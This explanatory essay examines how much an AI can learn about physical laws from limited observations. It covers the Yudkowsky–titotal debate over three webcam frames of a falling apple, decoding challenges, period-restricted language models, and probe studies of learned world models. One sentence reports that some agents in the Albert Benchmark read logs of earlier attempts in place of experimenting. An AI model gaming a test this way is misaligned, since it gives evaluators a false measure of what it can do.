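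Cohen and colleagues conclude that an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one, either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction. An advanced agent would have to be severely restricted to lose that ability. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly perfect rewards forever. An agent in a trap can still count as asymptotically optimal, because it is doing as well as any agent could from inside the trap.

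Many learning guarantees assume that the agent can recover from every mistake. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019) notes that methods that cannot reset the machine often require a path from every state to every other, which rules out many real systems. If two doors each lock behind the agent, it can find out what is behind only one of them, however much time it has.

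As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. Mentee calculates how much information it expects to gain from watching the mentor and hands over control more often when that amount is high. They prove that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that it hands over control less and less often. This does not guarantee the best possible performance. If the mentor never opens a certain door, the agent may never learn what is behind it.

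## What a few frames of a falling apple can establish

An agent that can't act has to work with whatever readings reach it. The best-known dispute over how far reasoning alone can make up for this limit concerns the three webcam frames mentioned in the first section. In that example, the agent can't move the camera, weigh the apple or drop a second object, but it can think for as long as it likes.

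### The message in the stars

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky introduces his claim about the apple with a story. One star per second suddenly brightens or dims, and astronomers record the changes as bits. Within five hours they notice that the sequence roughly repeats every 16,384 bits, or 512 groups of 32. The groups form a grid with 512 in each row, which ends after 256 rows, or 4,194,304 bits. The next grid arrives ten years later.

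Scientists spend the decade inventing theories. They show new students only the first 32 rows and test the students' ideas on the other 224, to guard against theories that merely fit the data. Two kinds of theory survive. One treats the grid as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by a fixed rule. The first 128 bits of the second grid are consistent with the objects having moved slightly, and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predict. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, and physicists have to revise the laws they had guessed. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

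Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He acknowledges that, even in theory, one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. This is because if a bit divides the hypotheses into groups with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, it eliminates an average of $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than one half.

This limit is very high. A single grid could in principle pick out one hypothesis from $2^{4{,}194{,}304}$, while one participant in the later debate guessed that general relativity would take less than a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, to write down. But the limit doesn't account for whether the bits are relevant to the question. A 400-megapixel photograph taken in a room with the lens cap on contains millions of numbers but almost no information about the room.

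### What the third frame adds

The lens cap example comes from titotal, a computational physicist and blogger who published a reply to Yudkowsky in 2023. In it, titotal grants that the first few frames would teach an agent a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, patches near its middle shift more than patches near its edges. Some patches disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. From this, an agent could reasonably guess that the red region is a solid, three-dimensional object.

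Suppose the camera takes 30 frames per second and each pixel covers one millimetre. An apple released at the first frame has fallen 5.4 millimetres by the second and 21.8 by the third. Two frames give only an average speed, so the agent needs the third to detect acceleration. If it rounds each position to the nearest pixel, its estimate of the acceleration can be wrong by up to 18%. It could reduce this error by using the apple's whole outline, as the researchers did with the crisp packet. But its answer would still be in pixels per frame per frame, because it doesn't know the size of a pixel or the time between frames.

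Further frames soon add little. Once twenty frames have shown a steady acceleration, the twenty-first mostly confirms it.

### Two apples and a breeze

Newton's law of gravitation makes a much stronger claim than that apples accelerate downwards. It states that all masses attract each other, including apples. titotal imagines two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart. The force between them is

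$$F=\frac{Gm^2}{r^2}\approx 2.7\times10^{-12}\ \text{newtons},$$

which would accelerate each apple at $2.7\times10^{-11}$ metres per second squared. (titotal gives an acceleration about ten times too small, and so estimates that the apples would take five days to meet in a vacuum. They would take a little over one.) Between the first frame and the third, each apple would move less than a thousandth of the width of an atom towards the other.

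By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times the gravitational attraction between two apples. More video might not solve the problem, because averaging removes only independent errors. Two neighbouring apples change the airflow around each other, which could push them together every time. Cavendish could measure such a small attraction only because he built a balance for the purpose and shielded it from air currents.

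In the video, two apples fall side by side with no visible attraction between them. titotal argues that to an agent that knows nothing about planets, this would look like evidence *against* Newton's law. Simpler explanations are that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, that the ground exerts a constant force on everything, or that objects naturally accelerate when nothing holds them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object more than $10^{25}$ times as heavy as the apple, with its centre thousands of kilometres away.

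Even an agent that suspected such an object could not work out how its pull depends on distance. Near the ground, the Earth's gravity changes by about three parts in ten million per metre of height, and the apple has fallen about two centimetres. One reader replied that an inverse-square law is a natural guess in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads evenly from a point covers a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. titotal agreed that the guess was worth considering but pointed out that three frames contain no evidence that the force varies with distance.

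General relativity is harder still to detect. Near the Earth's surface, its corrections to Newton's theory are around one part in a billion. A webcam pointed at an apple doesn't record the early evidence for the theory, which came from the drift in Mercury's orbit (43 arcseconds per century) and the bending of starlight that passes close to the Sun (1.75 arcseconds). An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.

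### Thinking of a theory and believing it

These numbers refute the claim as titotal reads it. He takes it to mean that a superintelligence would give Newtonian gravity a high probability after seeing three frames, and general relativity a decent probability after seeing one frame of an apple and one of grass. But Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be a hypothesis under direct consideration, "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". titotal also considers a reading in which the agent merely writes down the equations, but rejects it because a monkey at a typewriter could do that too.

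The weaker reading is true of a learner that uses Solomonoff induction, but only because its list of hypotheses includes general relativity before it sees any frames. Suppose the shortest program in which things accelerate downwards is 1,000 bits shorter than the shortest one with general relativity and a planet. The learner starts with odds of $2^{1000}$ to one against relativity. Both programs predict the same pixels, so the odds are unchanged after the third frame.

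For a learner with limited computing power, a theory is "under direct consideration" only if it is among the few that the learner spends time on. Neither side shows whether three frames would be enough for that. Seeing an apple speed up might well lead a mathematically gifted agent to think about acceleration, and even to wonder whether its camera was accelerating instead. This would be a promising start, since Einstein began from a similar thought, but it would only give the agent a reason to explore theories like general relativity, not to believe any of them.

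### Light, grass and the length of a law

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the fall is the least informative part of the video. Shadows on the apple show the direction of the light. Water droplets on its skin bend light, and a lens bends different colours by different amounts, which leaves coloured fringes at the edges of objects. An agent might infer the laws of electromagnetism from these clues, and then special relativity, which Einstein developed from those laws in 1905. Some readers also hoped the colours would reveal the spectrum of a hot body, the puzzle that led physicists to quantum theory.

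titotal answered that a webcam reduces the light at each point to three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. An agent that doesn't know how the colour filters work can't reconstruct a spectrum from three numbers. Another reader added that ordinary cameras are too noisy to record fine spectral lines by accident. The defenders described a possible route, but nobody showed that a real webcam image contains enough information to follow it.

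They also argued that apples and grass could not exist in a world with only Newton's mechanics, because it would have no chemistry. An agent that could simulate every simple universe might therefore favour those whose laws produce living things, cameras and people who point cameras at apples. Yudkowsky does not make this argument in the story. He writes only that a single frame might suggest general relativity to the agent if it showed a bent blade of grass, and he mentions the blade's "statics" (the balance of forces on it), not its chemistry.

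titotal had prepared for the argument from the existence of apples and grass. The post opens with a picture of an apple and one of grass, and invites readers to work out how a superintelligence could get from them to general relativity. Near the end titotal reveals that both pictures are computer-generated, by software that includes neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. One reader objected that somebody had to write the software, and that a universe with simple laws and a computer artist might still be the shortest explanation of the picture. That is a fair point about an unlimited learner. But many different physical laws might allow computers and artists, and the artist was free to draw an apple that obeyed none of them.

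The last argument was about simplicity. Einstein's field equation fits on one line:

$$R_{ik}-\tfrac12 g_{ik}R=-\kappa T_{ik}.$$

The left side of Einstein's field equation describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy that cause it. A defender suggested that the equation might be about as simple as Newton's law to a mind familiar with curved geometry. titotal replied that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols, and that a programmer simulating a falling apple would use neither theory, only a constant acceleration. The defender objected that this confuses a law that is quick to compute with one that is short to state.

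The defender is right that Solomonoff induction measures simplicity only by program length. But the learner's program has to print pixels, so besides the laws it must specify a planet, an apple, a camera and the camera's position. Another reader pointed out that these details probably take far more bits than the laws do. The learner might therefore prefer more complicated laws that make the details shorter to describe. Nobody in the debate calculated any of these lengths, so both sides are guessing about simplicity.

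### Knowledge that has to be built in order

In a second reply, the essay *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), a pseudonymous computer scientist assumes for the sake of argument that the frames contain enough information. The essay distinguishes the "maximum inference", everything that follows from the data, from what a learner can reach. For example, a map contains the shortest route through 200 cities, but no known method is guaranteed to find that route in a reasonable time on every map.

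According to the essay, a learner reaches new conclusions by applying concepts it already has. A child who can't multiply, for example, can't learn to raise numbers to powers. To get from pixels to gravity, a learner must first form concepts such as object, light, movement and acceleration, and forming each one takes processing. If it appears to skip a step, it must already have had the result.

The essay argues that giving the learner a structure suited to discovering gravity does not avoid this, because such a structure is itself knowledge. In its example, someone sets a neural network's parameters at random and, by impossible luck, gets exactly those of a fully trained model. The network then knows everything the trained model knows without having learned any of it. In practice, built-in knowledge has to come from a designer, evolution or earlier training. The author therefore thinks that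 a superintelligence with no knowledge of the world is a contradiction.

Readers cited AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level within hours, given only the rules. The author answered that this took a great deal of processing, because the program played a huge number of games. Another reader suggested that a superintelligence could hold millions of hypotheses at once and act on all of them without choosing one, but the author replied that it would still have to construct those hypotheses.

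The essay makes a good case that learning takes many steps, but not that each step takes long. Its author admits that the number of steps needed to discover gravity is unknown and might be quite small. AlphaZero shows that a fast computer can cover centuries of human learning in an afternoon, at least in a game whose rules it can simulate perfectly. The argument therefore counts against instant inference by a blank mind, but less strongly against Yudkowsky's story, in which a civilisation that already has advanced mathematics spends ten years on each grid.

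### Decoding unknown files

In 2022 one participant in the debate tested the story in practice by publishing a binary file of 134,080 bits. Readers had two weeks to work out what process had generated it, and they did so in two days.

The readers first noticed that every eighth byte took only a few values, which suggested a standard 64-bit format for decimal numbers. Decoded in that format, the file became a list of 2,095 numbers starting with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. Some numbers were half of an earlier one, and others came in pairs with opposite signs. One reader worked out the rule from these clues. At each step, it takes the next two numbers in the list, $x$ and $y$. If either is above 2 or below −2, it adds $x/2$ to the end of the list and moves on by one place. Otherwise it adds $xy+1$, $x-y$ and $y-x$, and moves on by two. A short program using this rule reproduced the file exactly.

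The contest's author counted this as a point in favour of intelligence but thought the puzzle had been too easy. The file used a format that every programmer knows, and it recorded every step of the process, whereas a scientist usually has only a few measurements of a much larger system.

A harder follow-up, *Challenge*, came from a program of about the same length that used only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists. Its author expected to be "shocked if anyone solved this one", and as of May 2024 nobody had posted a solution in the discussion. This is weak evidence that people can't solve it, because few may have tried so soon after the first contest. But the puzzle does illustrate that a short explanation can be hard to find. The program took nearly ten minutes to run, so testing a million such candidates one after another would take 19 years. The author estimated that a faster language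 would give a hundredfold speed-up, which would reduce this to about ten weeks.

Decoding a picture falls far short of discovering the physics of what it shows. In another test, a sceptic disguised a photograph as the output of an alien sensor. They split each 24-bit brightness value into groups, added error-checking bits and random noise, and recorded only one colour at each point. A reader found a recognisable image before understanding the format, then worked out the error-checking, the colour pattern and the formula for the noise. The photograph showed a bismuth crystal, which the reader could identify by finding the same picture online. But the reader said that a compact description of the file would contain no useful model of the crystal.

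Computers can automate the first step of such decoding. Hutson (2023), in *Here’s how we could begin decoding an alien message using math*, describes a method by Hector Zenil and colleagues for finding the dimensions of a message. They tested it on a picture that the Arecibo radio telescope beamed into space in 1974 as a string of 1,679 bits. The picture is 23 pixels wide and 73 tall, and at any other width it looks random.

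The method scores each possible arrangement for order in two ways. It cuts the arrangement into small patches and looks up how many programs in a catalogue of trillions of tiny ones would produce each patch. It also measures how far an image compressor can shrink the whole arrangement. When the researchers enlarged the picture sixfold and tried widths up to 200, the score peaked at the correct width of 138. They also recovered the original width of 23 after flipping a quarter of the bits.

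Shannon's theory helps explain why the width could be recovered despite so much noise. A channel that flips a quarter of its bits at random can still carry 0.19 bits per symbol, or about 317 bits over the whole message, and picking one width out of 200 takes fewer than 8 bits. The result makes the opening of Yudkowsky's story, in which astronomers find the rows of the grid, look realistic. But as Hutson notes, someone would still have to decide whether a shape in the picture was a body, a spacecraft, an equation or a smudge.

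### What Einstein had to go on

Yudkowsky uses Einstein as an example of a mind that wasted most of its data. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) starts from the opposite observation, that Einstein had very little data that required a new theory. Newton's theory had only one known failure, the drift in Mercury's orbit. Experiments had shown that gravity accelerates all bodies equally to within about one part in a billion. A system that looked for a better theory only when the old one made large errors would have had almost nothing to correct.

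Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds general rules in many examples, deduction works out what follows from given premises, and abduction invents a hypothesis to explain something puzzling. Einstein's main step was abductive. In 1907 he realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He later imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. Objects released in the box appear to fall, all at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that accelerating in the box and standing still in a gravitational field are physically equivalent.

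titotal's accelerating spaceship is the same box. titotal offers it as a rival to Newton's explanation, and a few frames cannot decide between them. Einstein treated the fact that nothing inside the box could decide between them as a clue to what gravity is. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a good enough mind can get an important hypothesis from a very ordinary observation.

The rest of the history supports titotal's argument. Einstein started with the laws of electromagnetism, special relativity and precise evidence that all bodies fall alike, which rested on centuries of other people's experiments. He still needed eight years to reach general relativity. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. In November 1915 he found that his new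 theory predicted Mercury's orbit correctly, a test that a falling apple could not have provided.

Zahavy argues that large language models can do induction and increasingly deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive step. Zahavy suggests that they could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. To find such assumptions themselves, they would need to experiment inside a realistic simulated world, as Einstein did in his imagination.

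The argument about missing errors applies to a learner that ignores small discrepancies, which Solomonoff's learner would not do. Each accurate record of Mercury's position would slightly favour a theory that predicted it better, and over enough records the advantage would become overwhelming. The claim about language models is also a prediction from how they work, not an experimental result. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced small new abstractions, though it also drew on ideas already in the literature. Mathematics doesn't require imagining falling bodies, so the result doesn't settle Zahavy's claim about physics, but it is evidence against a general inability to form new concepts.

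### A model that has read nothing after 1911

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a direct test in February 2026. Researchers would train a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

This task is much easier than Yudkowsky's in one respect. Three uncompressed webcam frames of 640 by 480 pixels contain less than three megabytes, nearly all of it about one apple and its surroundings. A library from 1911 contains the results of centuries of experiments, Riemann's geometry and Einstein's early papers on gravity. If a model passed the test, it would show that a machine can derive general relativity from that library, but not that it could do so from three frames.

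*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a journalist's article based on a feature in *Nature*, reports that early attempts have mostly failed. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He then described to it experiments such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave it Einstein's thought experiment about the accelerating box. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it usually only imitated the style of old physics texts.

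Its failure reveals little about what larger models could do. A related model, *GPT-1905*, has 3.29 billion parameters and trained on about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from before 1905. That is small by the standards of 2026, and the supply of old books and newspapers limits how much larger such models can become. *Introducing talkie* (2026) announced the largest one its makers knew of at the time, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens from before 1931. They planned a larger one. This model can't take Hassabis's test because its cutoff is later than general relativity, which dates from 1915, but its makers hoped to use it to predict later discoveries.

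Later knowledge was hard to keep out of the 1930 model, which could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a book, and scanned collections mix material from different periods. In Hassabis's test, a single misdated physics textbook could reveal the answer.

Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing worlds whose laws aren't in any book. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, does this in its Albert Benchmark, where AI agents must discover the hidden rules of simulated worlds by experiment. But in early runs, some agents found logs left by earlier attempts and tried to read those instead of experimenting.

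## What trained models have recovered from narrow data

People who build an artificial world know its hidden state and the rules that govern it, so they can check how much of either a trained model has recovered. Most of the models below learned only by predicting what came next in a stream of symbols, positions or images, without any description of what produced the stream.

### Reading a board from a list of moves

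In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on records of the board game Othello. Each record listed at most 60 moves, identified only by the square where a player placed a piece. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but the model learned to continue games with moves that were almost always legal.

To find out whether the model kept track of the pieces, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that calculates a chosen quantity from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). The probe could recover the board, and when the researchers changed the activations to match a different board, the model's moves changed to suit that board. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that even a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, could recover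 the board if it was trained to classify pieces as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

Good prediction, a decodable variable and a correct law are different kinds of evidence that a model has recovered its world. Good prediction is the weakest, because many mechanisms can predict the same stream equally well. A decodable variable shows that the activations contain information about something hidden, but the model may not use that information. The probe may also supply some of it, as the floor-plan network probably did with the memories of the blind navigation agents. The evidence for a correct law is stronger if the model correctly answers new questions that depend on that law. Even then, the evidence can't distinguish the true law from another that predicts all the same observations.

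### Beliefs about a hidden process

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers trained only to predict the next symbol form belief states about the process that generates the symbols.

One of their examples shows why this would help. A process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" can work out that the next digit is random and the one after it is 0. An observer who sees "10" also gives the next digit an even chance of being 0 or 1, but gives the digit after it only a 25% chance of being 0. The two observers make the same prediction about the next digit, but they need to remember different things to predict the one after it.

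In the main experiment, the process had three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and for this process the correct beliefs form a fractal. The transformer's final layer represented each input as 64 numbers, and a linear map from these numbers to the triangle reproduced the fractal. The map also worked on inputs that the researchers had not used to fit it. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and fitted a new map, all the points collapsed to the centre.

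A second process emitted two random digits and then a third that was 1 only if the first two differed. The process had 36 possible belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next digit. The transformer kept distinctions that did not affect its next prediction. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between its representations with the distances between the correct beliefs and found an $R^2$ of 0.95, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation that a fit explains. The $R^2$ was only 0.31 when they used the distances between next-digit predictions instead.

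These processes had at most five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformers used the beliefs to predict. The data also could not identify the process that produced them, because infinitely many hidden processes give the same symbols. The researchers expect transformers to learn beliefs about the smallest of these processes. The beliefs that keep recurring correspond to the states of the process's epsilon-machine, the counterpart of the epsilon-transducer for an observer that watches but does not act.

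Longer training does not always bring a model's beliefs closer to the correct ones. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on the three-state process for 10 million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. The error in the decoded beliefs fell steadily for most of that time, but in a single run of 100 million steps it eventually rose again and then began to level off. A transformer of finite size can't represent the correct beliefs exactly. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that training may have been moving the model's beliefs toward a nearby set that it could represent, and that they passed close to the correct ones on the way. A simple mathematical version of this idea reproduces the general shape of the error curve but does not match the measured errors.

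### A hidden variable in ordinary text

Real text is much harder to test, because nobody knows all the hidden variables behind it. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, addressed this by adding a known hidden variable. Jerpelea used the language model Gemma-2-2B to generate 400,000 short documents, and at every token pushed its activations in one of eight directions, each corresponding to a state on a ring. At each token, the state had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. The documents still looked like ordinary text, and each token carried only about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence about the state.

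Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on the documents alone. A linear probe of its activations identified the current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. An ideal observer, which knew the ring and had full access to the model that wrote the text, did so 76.2% of the time. The match with the ideal observer's beliefs was looser, with an $R^2$ of 0.49.

The transformer could have achieved most of this success without learning the ring. A second transformer, trained on text in which the state could jump to any other state, still identified the state 52% of the time on the original documents. But only the first transformer arranged its representations of the eight states in the order of the ring, which fitted best when Jerpelea compared all 2,520 possible orders. It had therefore learned something about the law governing how the state changes, as well as the state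 itself, from a signal of about a tenth of a bit per token.

For unaltered text, there are no known beliefs to compare with. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the activations of a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, and found 13 candidates. In a few of them, the position within the shape helped predict the text better than any single feature did. Levinson calls this preliminary evidence.

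### What a capable agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can give an agent goals and watch what it chooses can extract a model of the environment from those choices alone, if the agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals. The environment must have a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and rules that do not change. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment.

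Suppose a robot's command to advance works 90% of the time, and someone lets the robot choose between two goals. One is to press the left button and then have at most 80 of 100 attempts to advance succeed. The other is to press the right button and then have more than 80 of 100 succeed. A capable robot presses the right button. The person then repeats the offer with other numbers in place of 80. If the robot switches to the left button when the number reaches about 90, the person can infer the 90% probability from its choices without inspecting its program.

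The accuracy of the extracted model depends on the agent's skill and on the depth of its goals, which is the number of subgoals it can achieve in sequence. If the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent on all goals of depth up to $n$, the error in each extracted probability is at most

$$\big|\hat P-P\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} ,$$

where $P$ is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. For the robot's 90%, a depth of 101 and a failure rate $\delta$ of 10% give a maximum error of 0.045. With a failure rate of 90%, it is 0.13, but increasing the depth to 10,001 reduces it to 0.013. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have an accurate model if it can sometimes achieve very long goals.

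The agent may still know little about rare events. If a transition happens once in a thousand attempts, the maximum error at depth 101 and a 10% failure rate is 0.0047, nearly five times the transition's probability. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

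An experiment in an environment with 20 states and five actions recovered a fairly accurate model from an agent that failed completely at some goals. The average error fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, as in the theorem. But the theorem does not show that an agent uses the model to plan, or that it can acquire one. Anything that prevents an agent from learning its environment's law also prevents it from becoming this capable.

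### When the agent cannot see the state

The theorem assumes full observation, which an agent with a narrow sensor doesn't have. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) proved a version without this assumption that also allows the agent to choose at random, provided that its failure rate is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent.

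This is possible because the goals still refer to the hidden states. In the proof, the agent decides at the start which of two goals it is more likely to achieve, then moves at random. It can achieve a goal without noticing. To make the right choice every time, it must know the hidden probabilities. If every state gives the same reading, it cannot have learned them through its sensor, so someone would have had to build them in. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent in such a world does not need to know the hidden probabilities.

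In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) studies goals about observations, where an agent bets on whether a sequence of actions will lead to a particular kind of reading. If the agent bets well on average, it must usually know which side is more likely, at least when the chances are far from even. Simple bets reveal nothing more precise. If a lamp has a 60% chance of lighting up in one world and a 90% chance in another, the best bet is "light" in both.

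To recover the actual probability, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the lamp and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. A good agent prefers the lamp until the lottery's chance exceeds the lamp's. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and an average loss of $\bar\delta$ relative to the best choices, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most

$$2\bar\delta+\frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

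With ten lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error is at most 0.05. If the agent loses 1% on average, the limit rises to 0.15.

These bets recover the probabilities of future readings but not the hidden law, because different hidden laws can give the same readings. Nayebi also proves that the agent's memory must distinguish histories that call for different confident bets. In the ring of eight rooms with one lamp, an agent that saw the light seven steps ago should bet on light next, while one that saw it three steps ago should bet on darkness. Both have just seen a dark room, so an agent that remembers only its last reading must get at least one of these bets wrong.

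Goyal and Yadav reach a similar conclusion in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* for environments that can be restarted. An agent that is optimal for enough goals must contain a model of how its observations change, and slightly imperfect restarts add only a small error to the model extracted from the agent.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

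A model can predict its observations extremely well and still fail at a new task that depends on the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received only the positions of the suns and planets at regular intervals. Its predictions of the next positions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999 for solar systems outside its training data.

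The researchers then tested whether the transformer had learned Newton's mechanics. They trained it further on small sets of new examples, in which the right answer depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A few examples fit many rules, so how a model extends them to new cases shows which rules it favours. A model that organised its knowledge around these masses, positions and velocities should treat two situations alike when those quantities match. But this transformer often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for similar ones.

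It also did badly when the researchers trained it to predict the force of gravity. They used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions followed in each of five samples of solar systems. The program returned five different formulas. None was Newton's inverse-square law, and three did not involve distance. A model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time.

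The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the positions contain little information about that mass, which the force depends on. But a model that applied Newton's law with a guessed mass would still have made the force fall with the square of the distance. The search program also returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple rule, so the five formulas may partly reflect noise. Either way, the transformer had not learned a single law that applied to all five samples.

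Vafa and colleagues found a related failure in Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained models on a few examples, and checked whether two lists of moves that led to the same board received the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model, a transformer that had already learned to predict moves scored 0.70, and one with no previous training scored 0.71. When they trained a model to draw the board, it often got pieces wrong but still drew a board with exactly the right set of legal moves, so it had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move.

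This is consistent with the earlier finding that probes can recover the board from a model's activations, because activations can contain information that does not guide what the model does on a new task.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to the way Vafa and colleagues had presented the positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own symbol, so the transformer had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it never did so precisely. When Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that the model learned to correct small errors, its predictions of a simpler set of orbits improved.

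What the transformer learned then depended on how many past positions it could see. With 100 positions, a linear probe could read the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly ($R^2\approx0.998$), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the results reversed, and the probe could read the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse by geometry alone, but over a short interval $\Delta t$ Newton's mechanics gives

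$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}+\mathbf a_t\,(\Delta t)^2 ,$$

where $\mathbf r_t$ is the planet's position and $\mathbf a_t$ is its acceleration due to gravity. A model that sees only two positions has to work out the acceleration to predict the third.

The model given 100 positions predicted orbits better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Kepler's laws and Newton's law make the same predictions for a single planet around a fixed sun, so more orbits of this kind would not lead a model from one to the other. Liu and colleagues recovered the force by limiting the model's input, and they chose that limit because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two past positions.

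Two positions were enough partly because every sun in the data had the same mass. If the masses varied, as they did in the original experiment, the model would need at least a third position to measure the acceleration. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, so their results show that the force can be decoded from the model, but not that the model would apply it to a new problem. They suggest that a model based on forces would cope better with situations unlike its training data, but this is still speculation.

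### A pendulum that gains energy

In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) tested whether a decoded variable affected a model's predictions. Bao trained DreamerV3, a video-prediction model, on 204 short clips of a frictionless pendulum. A single frame shows the pendulum's angle but not its speed, so the model had to infer the speed from several frames.

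Bao searched the activations for a quantity that stayed constant during each clip but differed between clips, without using the pendulum's true energy. In three separately trained models, this quantity correlated with the energy at about 0.97. However, the same search reached 0.91 in one of six untrained models, whose parameters were random. Even a random network can preserve information about the angle and speed in scrambled form, and a flexible enough formula can calculate the energy from that information.

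Two further tests gave better evidence. When Bao trained models on a pendulum that loses energy to friction, the search no longer found a constant quantity. Bao then let the original models predict 50 steps ahead without new frames. The quantity that should have stayed constant began to drift, as if the imagined pendulum were gaining or losing energy. Moving it back towards its starting value at every step reduced the error in the predicted video by 2.9% to 3.5%. Similar corrections based on random quantities usually made the predictions worse, with a median increase in error of 54%.

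The models had learned a physical constraint from the video, but their predictions did not fully satisfy it. The energy-based correction brought only a small improvement, and in one of the three models, three of the 20 random corrections worked better. Bao does not know why that model differed and has not yet tested the method on systems with collisions or several moving objects.
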